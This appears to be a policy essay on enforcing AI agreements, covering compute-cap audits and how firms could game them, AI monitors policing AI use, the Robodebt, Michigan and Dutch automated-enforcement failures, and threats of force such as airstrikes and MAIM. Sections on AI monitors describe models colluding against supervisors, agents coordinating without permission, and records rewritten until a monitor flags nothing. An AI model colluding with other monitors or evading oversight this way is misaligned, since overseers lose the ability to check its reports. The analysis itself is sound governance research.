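In one example of a company that isn't limiting capabilities research, 64% of computing power goes to that research and 19% to serving customers. Cutting the research share to 15% would be a drastic change, and competition would give the company a strong incentive to understate it.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that the auditor has to establish that the company uses the visible computing power as it claims and that it isn't using more elsewhere. Dean and Larsen concede that their baseline method isn't robust enough to establish either when the pressure to cheat is strong. They worry most about two kinds of gaming, both of which can happen without deliberate deception.

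One way to hide a violation is to use computing power outside the company's logs. Lifland gives the example of a developer that does its research with another company's AI model, so the work appears in the other company's records as serving a customer. The second way is to class capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen define capabilities research as any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that it is hard to define crisply. A team that sincerely believes its project is about safety will tend to label it that way, especially when capabilities research is rationed. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that such technical ambiguities create loopholes in any law that relies on counting computing power.

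The random sample offers some protection against mislabelling. Suppose 10% of the computing power labelled as harmless went to capabilities research, and the auditor would recognise half of such projects from their descriptions. A sample of 30 would then have a 79% chance of exposing at least one mislabelled project. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be 26%. Repeating the draw every two weeks helps less than it seems to, because a description that misled the auditor once would probably do so again.

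Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional measures, an audit could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure. They would have companies state explicitly that they do not use outside computing power or mislabel research in these ways, so that a company that did would be making a false statement instead of exploiting an ambiguity. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report twice a year how much computing each customer used, backed by billing records. An auditor could also compare those reports with a developer's logs, much as the IRS compares tax returns with wage reports. This would reveal rented chips, but not research done through another developer's model.

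The 6% is a forecast for a proposed system. If it means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research might really be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. That would still be a large cut from 64%, so the cap could slow the company down considerably. But the slowdown would help little if the hidden 6% were enough to train one dangerous model.

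Auditors would also need far more access than they have now. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. Competitors would presumably need assurance near the top level to trust that a cap was being followed.

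Penalties matter even when the audit rate is 100%. Dean and Larsen would first put the reports under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in under half an hour, so they want to move the reports as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as companies' financial disclosures. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures much more carefully themselves, though leaders could still lie or not know about a conspiracy among their staff.

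## Using AI systems to police the use of AI

Most ways of raising the probability of detection produce records, such as account logs, suppliers' reports and lists of jobs run on AI chips. People can't read them all, so an enforcer would probably delegate the work to AI and would then depend on the practice it is meant to limit.

### What it costs to read everything

AI models process text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each produced 10,000 tokens a week, counting the answers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that in July 2025, 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. At that rate, 10,000 tokens would allow nearly 400 for each message and its answer, which is plausible.

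The total would be 12 trillion tokens a week, or about 9 trillion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week gets through 600,000 words, so reading it all would take 15 million people working full time, one for every 80 users. An AI model at $0.10 per million tokens could read it for $1.2 million a week, or about $62 million a year.

That price is realistic for a small model. In 2025 Google charged $0.10 per million tokens of input for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and OpenAI charged $0.05 for GPT-5 nano. Output costs more, but a monitor needs to write only a few words about each conversation. A stronger model at $5 per million tokens would cost $60 million a week. Agents process far more text than people do. If agents made the logs a hundred times longer, the small model would cost about $6 billion a year, still less than the $9.6 billion for human audits in the earlier example.

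The Stasi, communist East Germany's secret police, needed far more people. By 1989 it had almost 100,000 full-time employees and up to twice as many informants, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Exorcizing the Stasi* (1991). That was roughly one employee for every 170 of East Germany's 16 million or so inhabitants. At that ratio, watching 1.2 billion users would take about 7 million employees. The $62 million would pay only about 1,250 people at $50,000 each, or about one per million users. The comparison is a little unfair, because Stasi officers also recruited informants, opened letters and intimidated people. Still, the cost of staff used to limit how many people a state could watch, and AI would largely remove that limit.

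Investigating the monitor's flags would cost more than the reading. If it wrongly flagged one user in 10,000 each week, it would produce 120,000 false positives. Spending an hour on each would take 3,000 full-time investigators and, at $50 an hour, cost $6 million a week, five times as much as the reading. An enforcer short of money would be tempted to automate the investigations too.

### How the enforcer comes to depend on its monitor

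1. Policing is a function of the state, so an enforcer that hands it to AI is itself delegating. Keeping an inspector to sign the accusations may not change this. By the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, a score that inspectors almost always follow is already an automated decision.
2. The monitor can make mistakes, and someone could tamper with it, so it needs checking. If people can't read the logs, they can't fully check the monitor's reading of them either. A second AI system could, but it would need checking as well.
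3. The people in charge see only what the monitor reports. If it flags 1,000 firms and investigators confirm 900 violations, they know that 90% of its flags are right. They don't know whether it missed 100 violators or 100,000.
4. The enforcer stops hiring and training human inspectors. After a few years, switching the monitor off would end enforcement, and firms that comply only because others do would start to cheat. The enforcer therefore keeps the monitor running even when it knows about serious faults.

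The second step is more worrying if AI systems might work together against the people supervising them. Incidents in 2026 showed that AI agents can coordinate without permission, and researchers have warned that models' written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

Some evidence for the fourth step comes from governments that already rely on software to find fraud. In May 2026 NL Times, an English-language news site, reported that a Dutch commission wanted a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination. According to NL Times, the commission accepted that stopping would significantly affect government agencies, but warned of lasting social damage if they continued without strong safeguards.

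*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) gives a more pessimistic forecast, based on a simulation of how institutions lose the ability to challenge AI decisions. In the simulation, the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These numbers depend on assumptions about how fast human skills decay, so they are weak evidence about timing. The mechanism is plausible, though, because people who never investigate cases will probably get worse at investigating them.

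### AI on both sides of the search

In August 2026, Daley pointed out in War on the Rocks, a defence and security publication, that AI would have three roles in an agreement. The agreement would limit AI, but AI could also be used to monitor compliance and to evade that monitoring. Progress in one role can create problems in another.

Daley's main example is a deal between the United States and China to declare large training runs. Software that can find a hidden run in records of chips and power use can also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. The inspected country may refuse to hand over these records because of what better software could later extract from them, and that software would then have less to analyse.

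Arms control negotiators had a similar problem in 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so a complete ban needed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven, partly because inspections could also be used for spying. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley argues that the two numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, which no instrument could have settled.

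Daley proposes that the monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected party should be able to verify what left the building. Daley acknowledges that it is still conjecture whether this would work against a state. The separation would be even harder for everyday delegation. To judge whether a courier manager really considered a driver's case, a monitor would probably have to read the file, including anything in it about the driver's health or family.

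Evasion would also get easier. The courier company could have its own model examine the records it plans to submit and rewrite them until nothing looked suspicious. If it obtained the enforcer's model, it could test the records on that model before submitting them. The enforcer would then have a reason to keep its model secret, which would make the model harder for anyone else to check.

### Robodebt

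Governments have already automated enforcement with much simpler software, mostly against people who claim benefits. Australia used its Robodebt scheme to find people who had been overpaid social security. Payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the scheme took income from tax records covering longer periods and spread it evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a waiter earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the second half. The software would count him as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which he earned nothing, and calculate that he had been overpaid. Unless he could disprove this, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, he would owe the money and could face a 10% penalty.

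Before the Robodebt scheme, officials reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies each financial year, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that by late 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. The pace had risen about 50-fold, largely because officials no longer had to establish that a debt existed.

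Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The judge also noted many documented deaths connected to the debts. The government had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and two court settlements.

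Several people and bodies could have stopped Robodebt much earlier. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. Recipients could ask for a review, but the letters didn't explain the basis of the debt, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*. Some people took their cases to a tribunal and won, but the department rejected the tribunal's reasoning and carried on. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal would have made the rulings public, so the government kept them out of sight by not appealing.

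The extracts in Self Employed Australia also describe how, in 2017, two departments deceived the Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints. Reports to the minister in 2016 had praised the number of reviews and the savings but left out staff concerns. According to a whistleblower, staff were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence people had already provided.

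Even the courts did not have all the evidence at first. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement of A$112 million and found little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. The inquiry then released thousands of documents, which led to new claims that some officials had known it was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million. The court expects the last payments by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

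### Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide whether people had committed fraud. The system, MiDAS, ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015, according to Government Technology, and falsely accused about 20,000 people. It flagged 53,633 cases in all, and a state review of some of them found that 93% of the accusations were wrong, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports.

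The accused had a right to appeal, but many could not do so in time. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had not properly notified people. The errors lasted 22 months, but people waited nearly nine years for a settlement, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

The Dutch tax authority used software to choose which childcare benefit claims to investigate. Its risk model treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud, and NL Times reports that the authority later scrapped it as discriminatory. Officials examined the flagged claims themselves but didn't know why the model had flagged them. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that parents, journalists, politicians and oversight bodies couldn't get meaningful information about how the model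 worked.

The tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents. Software was only part of the cause; officials also interpreted the law rigidly and recovered money ruthlessly. The highest administrative court ruled strictly for years and began to consider whether repayments were proportionate only in 2019, according to Verfassungsblog (2021). The scandal became public in 2018 and brought down the government in 2021.

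The Dutch parliament asked the Venice Commission, which advises European countries on constitutional law, why the checks on power had failed. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) summarises the commission's conclusion that the failures were serious and involved all branches of government, but that the rule of law had eventually worked, though it worked very slowly for the parents. Officials finished assessing more than 69,000 applications for redress only at the end of 2025, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publication service. By then they had paid more than €1.7 billion, according to the Dutch senate's website, Eerste Kamer (2026). Recognised victims received an average of €40,400. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), from July 2026,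 still describes work on the scheme and includes answers to questions about whether some parents had received too much.

Large companies accused of unsanctioned automation would be much better able to defend themselves than benefit claimants were, though a sole trader might not be. The three cases also provide little evidence of how many violators the software missed, because people the state wrongly accuses may complain but violators who escape have no reason to.

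### Letting AI flag and people decide

The most obvious safeguard is to let AI choose suspects but require a person to make every accusation. Michigan provides a rough test, because staff at its Unemployment Insurance Agency had some involvement in about 28,000 cases, in addition to the fully automatic ones. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases involving staff and overturned 47.5% of those, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). That is about half the error rate of the fully automatic cases, although the staff may have handled different kinds of case.

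In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged quarterly wage reports, much the same mistake as in Robodebt. Staff who accepted those figures could read every file carefully and still reach the wrong answer. A reviewer therefore needs evidence that didn't come from the monitor. In the courier company's case, the reviewer might interview managers and drivers before accusing the company of letting software close accounts.

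Human decisions take days or weeks instead of seconds, but the delay matters little for most delegation, which does harm only as it accumulates. If a single system is dangerous, the monitor could suspend access at once while a person decides whether to punish anyone. But suspensions also hurt people if reviews fall behind. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a think tank's news site, reports that the state's unemployment agency still had about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022, after the pandemic, and had not made payments in nearly 80% of them.

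### Random checks by people

To find the violations an AI monitor misses, people have to examine a random sample of the cases it passed as harmless, not just the cases it flagged. If one in 10,000 unflagged users had committed a violation, inspectors would need to check about 30,000 users to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At an hour per user, this would take 15 people a full year. If the rate were one in a million, they would need to check about 3 million users.

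Random checks are therefore practical for finding common failures, and they don't slow enforcement because inspectors can do them while the monitor keeps running. But they require people to read the private conversations of users whom nobody suspects. Inspectors could read fewer of these conversations by testing the monitor with planted violations, as they might test the courier manager, provided that the monitor can't distinguish planted violations from real ones.

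A check helps only if somebody acts on the result. A Robodebt pilot suggested that 60% of the planned interventions would produce probably inaccurate debts, according to the extracts in Self Employed Australia, but the department went ahead anyway. Because the enforcer may prefer not to know the results, an outside body should draw the sample and publish the findings.

### Rival monitors

Different parties, such as two governments or a labour ministry and a trade union, could each run their own monitor, so that nobody could hide violations by controlling one of them. If two monitors each missed 20% of violations independently, only 4% would get past both. Monitors built on the same model, or trained on the same examples, would tend to miss the same violations, so close to 20% could still get past both. Monitors that coordinated with each other would give no protection.

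Reading the logs twice would add only $1.2 million a week in the earlier example. Disagreements between the two monitors would be a bigger problem. If a flag from either monitor were enough to start an investigation, up to 240,000 innocent users could come under suspicion each week, and investigating them would take 6,000 people. If both monitors had to agree, fewer innocent users would be flagged, but 36% of violations would be missed, compared with 4% if either flag were enough. A second organisation would also hold everyone's private data.

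Two systems' records can disagree even when nobody has broken the rules. Robodebt treated a mismatch between tax and benefit records as a debt unless the person could explain it. Comparing suppliers' reports with firms' declarations, as the previous section suggested, could go wrong in the same way if the enforcer fined firms automatically. A courier company might appear to have 40,000 undeclared scores because its supplier had recorded another client's scores under the courier's name.

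Sahoo is more sceptical, arguing that using one AI-dependent institution to correct another fails because both lose human judgement for the same reasons. That seems too strong for monitors whose owners want to catch each other out, but it is a fair warning about two agencies that buy the same product and answer to the same minister.

### Simple tools that outsiders can inspect

An enforcer could use fixed rules that anyone can read instead of language models, but simplicity alone would not have prevented Robodebt. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the government had hoped to use AI but used coded rules instead after advisers at a national research agency warned that the data might not be good enough. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the inquiry describing the system as extremely rigid and unable to depart from its instructions.

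A critic can find the mistake in a simple rule by hand, but needs to see the rule and have somewhere to take the complaint. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that agencies publish their rules and algorithms in a form that independent experts can examine, explain automated decisions in plain language and give people a clear way to seek review. It also recommended a body with the power to audit automated decisions, publication of important tribunal rulings and a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman.

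Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms better protect individual rights but do little about the deeper causes of such failures. In Robodebt, one of those causes was pressure to save money. An AI enforcer would be under pressure to show other members that it was catching violators, and it could easily do so by counting accusations.

Simple tools work as fast as complex ones, and that speed is dangerous when they are wrong. An enforcer could limit the number of accusations each week to what its staff and the appeal body can handle, and put the rest in a queue. This would catch fewer violators, but a faulty rule would also harm fewer people before somebody noticed.

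Enforcers should also be able to switch a tool off. Michigan stopped letting software decide fraud cases on its own in 2015, but in December 2023 it was still waiting to replace its technology from that period, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023). An enforcer could reduce its dependence on a tool by having human inspectors handle a share of cases from start to finish, and by turning the monitor off for a week each year to see what the inspectors can manage without it.

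Publishing the rules also helps violators avoid them. If a firm knew that the enforcer investigated anyone who approved more than 60 dismissals an hour, it could program its software to approve 59. Fixed rules work best when they rely on facts that a firm can't easily change by itself, such as a supplier's record of how many drivers it scored.

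## Using force against states that stay outside

An enforcer can use audits, supplier reports and AI monitors only where the government allows it. A holdout, a state that refuses to join an agreement or joins but does not comply, can turn inspectors away at the border. The members must then either tolerate its violations or put pressure on it, which can lead to war.

### From a demand to a war

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires only its members to explain suspected violations and admit inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can demand that it explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If doubts remain, the treaty's executive council can call an inspection, and the suspected state must open the site within 24 hours. Officials may meanwhile watch the site and search anyone who leaves.

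| Step | What the enforcer must know first | How the target can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for inspection | Which site to visit, and why | Refuse, stall, or empty the building |
| Economic measures | Which imports the target can't replace | Smuggle, or trade with other holdouts |
| Cyber sabotage | What equipment and software the site uses, and a way in | Disconnect the site, restore backups, attack in return |
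| Strikes on data centres or chip plants | Exact location and purpose, and whether copies of the model exist elsewhere | Bury or disperse the chips, add air defences, strike back |
| War | Whether the target would use nuclear weapons, and who would govern afterwards | Fight on, call in allies, escalate |

Trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans work slowly against a state that already has the chips it needs. Sabotage and strikes are faster, but a trained model is a file, so destroying one copy achieves little if the owner keeps another. Bombing chip plants would make little sense against most holdouts, because the most advanced plants are in Taiwan and a holdout's existing chips would keep working.

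A state that expects an air raid can put its chips inside a mountain, but it still has to power them. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, estimates that the generators in Cheyenne Mountain, an American military bunker, could run about 10,000 advanced AI chips on roughly one tanker truck of diesel a day. Spies would probably notice the 20 trucks a day needed for a site with 200,000 chips, but a single truck would look like an ordinary delivery to a remote base.

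### Proposals to strike data centres

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the bluntest proposal in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 article for TIME. He called for a worldwide ban on large training runs and said governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He argued that they should fear a war less than a breach of the ban. Some readers thought he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He denied this in a reply reproduced in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, but confirmed that he favoured destroying a rogue data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons.

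Article XII of a treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would let any member take "protective actions" when there is credible evidence that a state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, is developing superintelligence or is about to start. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing facilities. They must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies, members must first try gentler measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

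The attacker has to state publicly which activity it is targeting and what would end the attack. It may not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews each action and can call for sanctions against an attacker that went too far. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that members need not enforce the ban on outsiders themselves, but must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by others.

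Arms treaties usually leave such threats implicit. Scher and colleagues state theirs openly because they think a clear threat deters better and because written conditions make abuse easier to recognise. However, only members promise not to retaliate, and a state outside the treaty would probably regard a protective action as an ordinary act of war.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Rival states might threaten each other's AI projects even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear deterrence. They argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could overwhelm it. Each would spy on the other's projects, then sabotage them covertly, then attack them openly with cyberweapons, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every state expects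 this, none has much reason to try to build such an AI.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is mainly meant to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. Unlike nuclear deterrence, it involves attacking before the harm occurs, in order to prevent it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

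Most critics doubt that states could monitor their rivals well enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal suggests. A government might attack too early because of poor intelligence, or too late because a breakthrough surprised it. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, has warned that recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, with or without MAIM. This reply works against people who would let the race continue, but less well against those who want to reduce the fear driving it.

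Another objection concerns the size of the penalty. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state which stops voluntarily loses its programme, and so does a state whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose success is worth $V$, the project costs $k$, and the chance of sabotage is $q$. Trying then earns

$$(1-q)V - k$$

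on average, and stopping earns nothing. With $V = 1{,}000$ and $k = 50$, a 90% chance of sabotage would still leave the state 50 ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat forces a determined rival to spend heavily on protecting its project, which slows it down and reveals its intentions. But protection lowers $q$ as well as raising $k$, so it could make the project more attractive.

Protecting AI projects also removes the milder options for stopping them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or copying their rivals' work. The two therefore want states to avoid heavy protection, but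 a government that fears attack may be reluctant to agree. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is sceptical of the whole scheme.

Two of the RAND critics have since proposed relying less on threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry and the systems around it resilient enough to survive a rival's advance or attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience reduces the advantage of developing advanced AI first, so a government has less reason to panic. It would not protect anyone from a system that escaped its makers' control, the danger that most worries Yudkowsky and MIRI.

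### What force did to Iraq's and Iran's nuclear programmes

On 7 June 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel knew exactly where the reactor was, but experts still dispute whether Iraq could have used it to make a bomb while French technicians and international inspectors were visiting.

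The raid destroyed the reactor but probably strengthened Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) draws on Iraqi sources to argue that the programme had been drifting before the raid, and that Saddam Hussein responded with a larger, secret project to enrich uranium. Foreign intelligence agencies missed most of it. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the Gulf War began in 1991, and UN inspectors later found more than 20.

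Those inspectors, backed by sanctions, dismantled the programme, which the bombing had not done. In December 1998, after Iraq obstructed inspections, American and British forces bombed it for four days in Operation Desert Fox, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for protective actions. The inspectors had left just before the raids and did not return for almost four years, so the raids left outsiders knowing less about Iraq's weapons than before.

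By 2002, American intelligence agencies had wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors who returned that November found no sign of one, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded the next year that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. By the end of 2011, the war had killed nearly 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians, and cost the United States about $800 billion.

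Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly built together, caused far fewer deaths. The program got into the control systems of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz and made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Its designers must have known the plant's equipment in great detail. It probably broke about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. American officials privately claimed that it set Iran back 18 months to two years, but outside experts doubted this because Iran replaced the machines within months and kept enriching. The code also spread to computers in other countries, where security researchers analyzed it.

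Iran's nuclear programme shrank most under the 2015 agreement, under which Iran gave up about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and nearly all of its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018. By June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and nine days later American bombers hit three nuclear sites, including Fordow, which is built inside a mountain. The attackers knew where the main plants were but disagreed about what Iran intended. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Iran reported more than 1,000 dead, and its missiles killed about 30 people in Israel. A leaked early American assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear work by a few months, while the Pentagon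 later said up to two years. Iran then restricted inspections, and in November 2025 international inspectors still could not verify what had happened to its enriched uranium.

A strike can sometimes do more than delay a nuclear program. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. But Syria depended on foreign help and soon fell into civil war, whereas Iraq and Iran had their own scientists and governments determined to continue. Force delayed their programs by months or years, and the programs were cut back most when inspectors had access. A large AI developer would resemble Iran more than Syria, because its researchers would survive the loss of a building.

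### An economy has no Fordow

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that both the airstrike proposal and MAIM assume that others can monitor dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. A single huge training run comes reasonably close to meeting this condition. Delegation does not, because the violations are part of how a holdout's economy ordinarily runs, as when courier companies use software to dismiss drivers and ministers sign texts that nobody has worked through.

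A rough test shows what this does to the case for a strike. Let $H$ be the harm a violation would cause, $s$ the share of it that a strike would prevent, $r$ the chance that the intelligence is right, and $C$ the harm done by the strike and any retaliation. A strike does more good than harm only if

$$rsH > C.$$

With $H = 1{,}000$ and $C = 100$, a strike on a secret training run at one site, where $r = 0.8$ and $s = 0.5$, prevents 400 units of harm on average and passes the test. If the intelligence were as poor as that on Iraq in 2003, with $r$ at perhaps 0.1, the strike would prevent 50 units and fail the test. If the same harm came from delegation spread evenly over 500 data centres, destroying one would prevent only 2 units, even with perfect intelligence. That is far below $C$, and the work would probably move to the other 499. Destroying all of them would prevent 1,000 units, but $C$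 would total 50,000.

The actual damage would be greater, because the same machines may also handle hospital records and payments. Hendrycks and colleagues want attackers to spare data centres that run consumer AI services, which most delegation relies on. They also don't offer MAIM as a remedy for the gradual erosion of human control, which they discuss under economic competitiveness.

Intelligence agencies would struggle even to establish the violation. Scher and Thiergart point out that an enforcer can monitor how a model is being used only if it knows about every running copy. It would also have to find out from abroad whether officials had read what they signed. If it attacked, it would have no clear point at which to stop. A state can hand over centrifuges or chips to show that it has given in, but it has no comparable way to prove that its managers are making their own decisions again.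 Under Article XII, an attack ends when the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ceased, and nobody could honestly certify that about delegation.

### When force could be proportionate

The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", or with the Security Council's authorisation. Many lawyers accept that a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen. They often cite the American Secretary of State Daniel Webster, who wrote in 1841 that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". The threat from a half-built data centre would hardly meet that standard. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Osirak, which Israel had called self-defence.

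Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence would threaten everyone so quickly that self-defence has to start earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, saying that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war. Rehman and colleagues, by contrast, call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. The disagreement is mostly factual. If a project had a good chance of killing everyone, bombing an isolated building to stop it would be proportionate by almost any moral standard. But governments disagree about that chance, and a holdout that thought it negligible would see the bombing only as an attack on its industry.

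Force could be proportionate against an AI system that might cause mass deaths by itself, if gentler measures had failed or there was no time to try them, and if a strike would probably stop the system without provoking something worse. The last condition excludes some of the gravest violations. If a nuclear power let an AI system decide when to launch its missiles, an attack on its command centre might start the war that the rule was meant to prevent. Everyday delegation would not justify force, because its harm builds up over years and leaves time for other remedies.

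### Why some want the threat anyway

A list of bombed reactors may understate how useful force is, because it omits cases where the threat alone worked. Nobody can count the governments that never started a nuclear programme because they expected it to be destroyed. Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq, although sanctions and years of negotiation also played a part.

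The threat might also persuade others to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years. Neither government has much reason to give up its lead if a third country can take it. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt without a way to detect and stop violations. If the two strongest AI powers backed the threat, it might need to deter only a few capable outsiders, most of whom would expect to lose a confrontation.

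This argument is serious when applied to a ban on superintelligence. It requires the target to believe that it will be attacked if it continues and left alone if it stops. Libya's example weakened the second belief. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow the leader who had disarmed, and North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons. With everyday delegation, the target would not hold the first belief either, because it would know that no government would start a war over another country's insurers letting software refuse claims.

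## Choosing the enforcer: one dominant state or a multilateral body

Before anyone can punish a government for breaking an agreement, someone has to decide that it did. Both jobs could go to one dominant state, the United States and China together, a club of willing states, or a universal body that any country can join.

| | One dominant state | US–China pair | Club of willing states | Universal body |
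|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours to days | Fast if both agree, otherwise stuck | Weeks to months | Months to years |
| Information | Its own spies and suppliers | Each can see inside the other | Pooled intelligence and sales records | Declared sites, plus members' tips |
| Legitimacy | Low abroad | Low among the other 191 UN members | Fair inside, low outside | Highest |
| Willingness to punish allies | Low, and lower still for itself | Each shields its friends | Varies with the club's courts | Depends on who protects the violator |
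| Who can restrain it | Its own courts and legislature | Only the other partner | Members and their courts | Member votes, great powers above all |

### The case for a dominant state

The argument for a dominant enforcer comes from economic history. Charles Kindleberger's *The World in Depression* (1973) argues that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because the world economy needed one country to keep its markets open, keep lending abroad and rescue banks in a panic, and none did. Britain could no longer afford to, and the United States could but refused.

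Political scientists call the general idea hegemonic stability theory, where a hegemon is a state strong enough to set rules for others. Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) applied similar reasoning to security but took a less favorable view of dominant states. Gilpin argued that they make rules that suit themselves, and that upholding those rules tends to become more expensive just as rivals catch up.

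Suppose enforcing an AI agreement costs 200 units a year and prevents 1,000 units of harm. A state that would suffer 30% of the harm gains 300 by paying the whole bill, so it can act without a vote or anyone's contribution. A state that would suffer 5% gains only 50 and waits for somebody else to pay. The dominant state pays as long as

$$bH > C,$$

where $b$ is its share of the harm, $H$ the harm prevented and $C$ the cost. Once its share drops below 20%, it stops. Duncan Snidal pointed out in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that a small group can replace a declining hegemon. Two states with 15% each would together gain 300, but neither would pay alone, so they would have to bargain.

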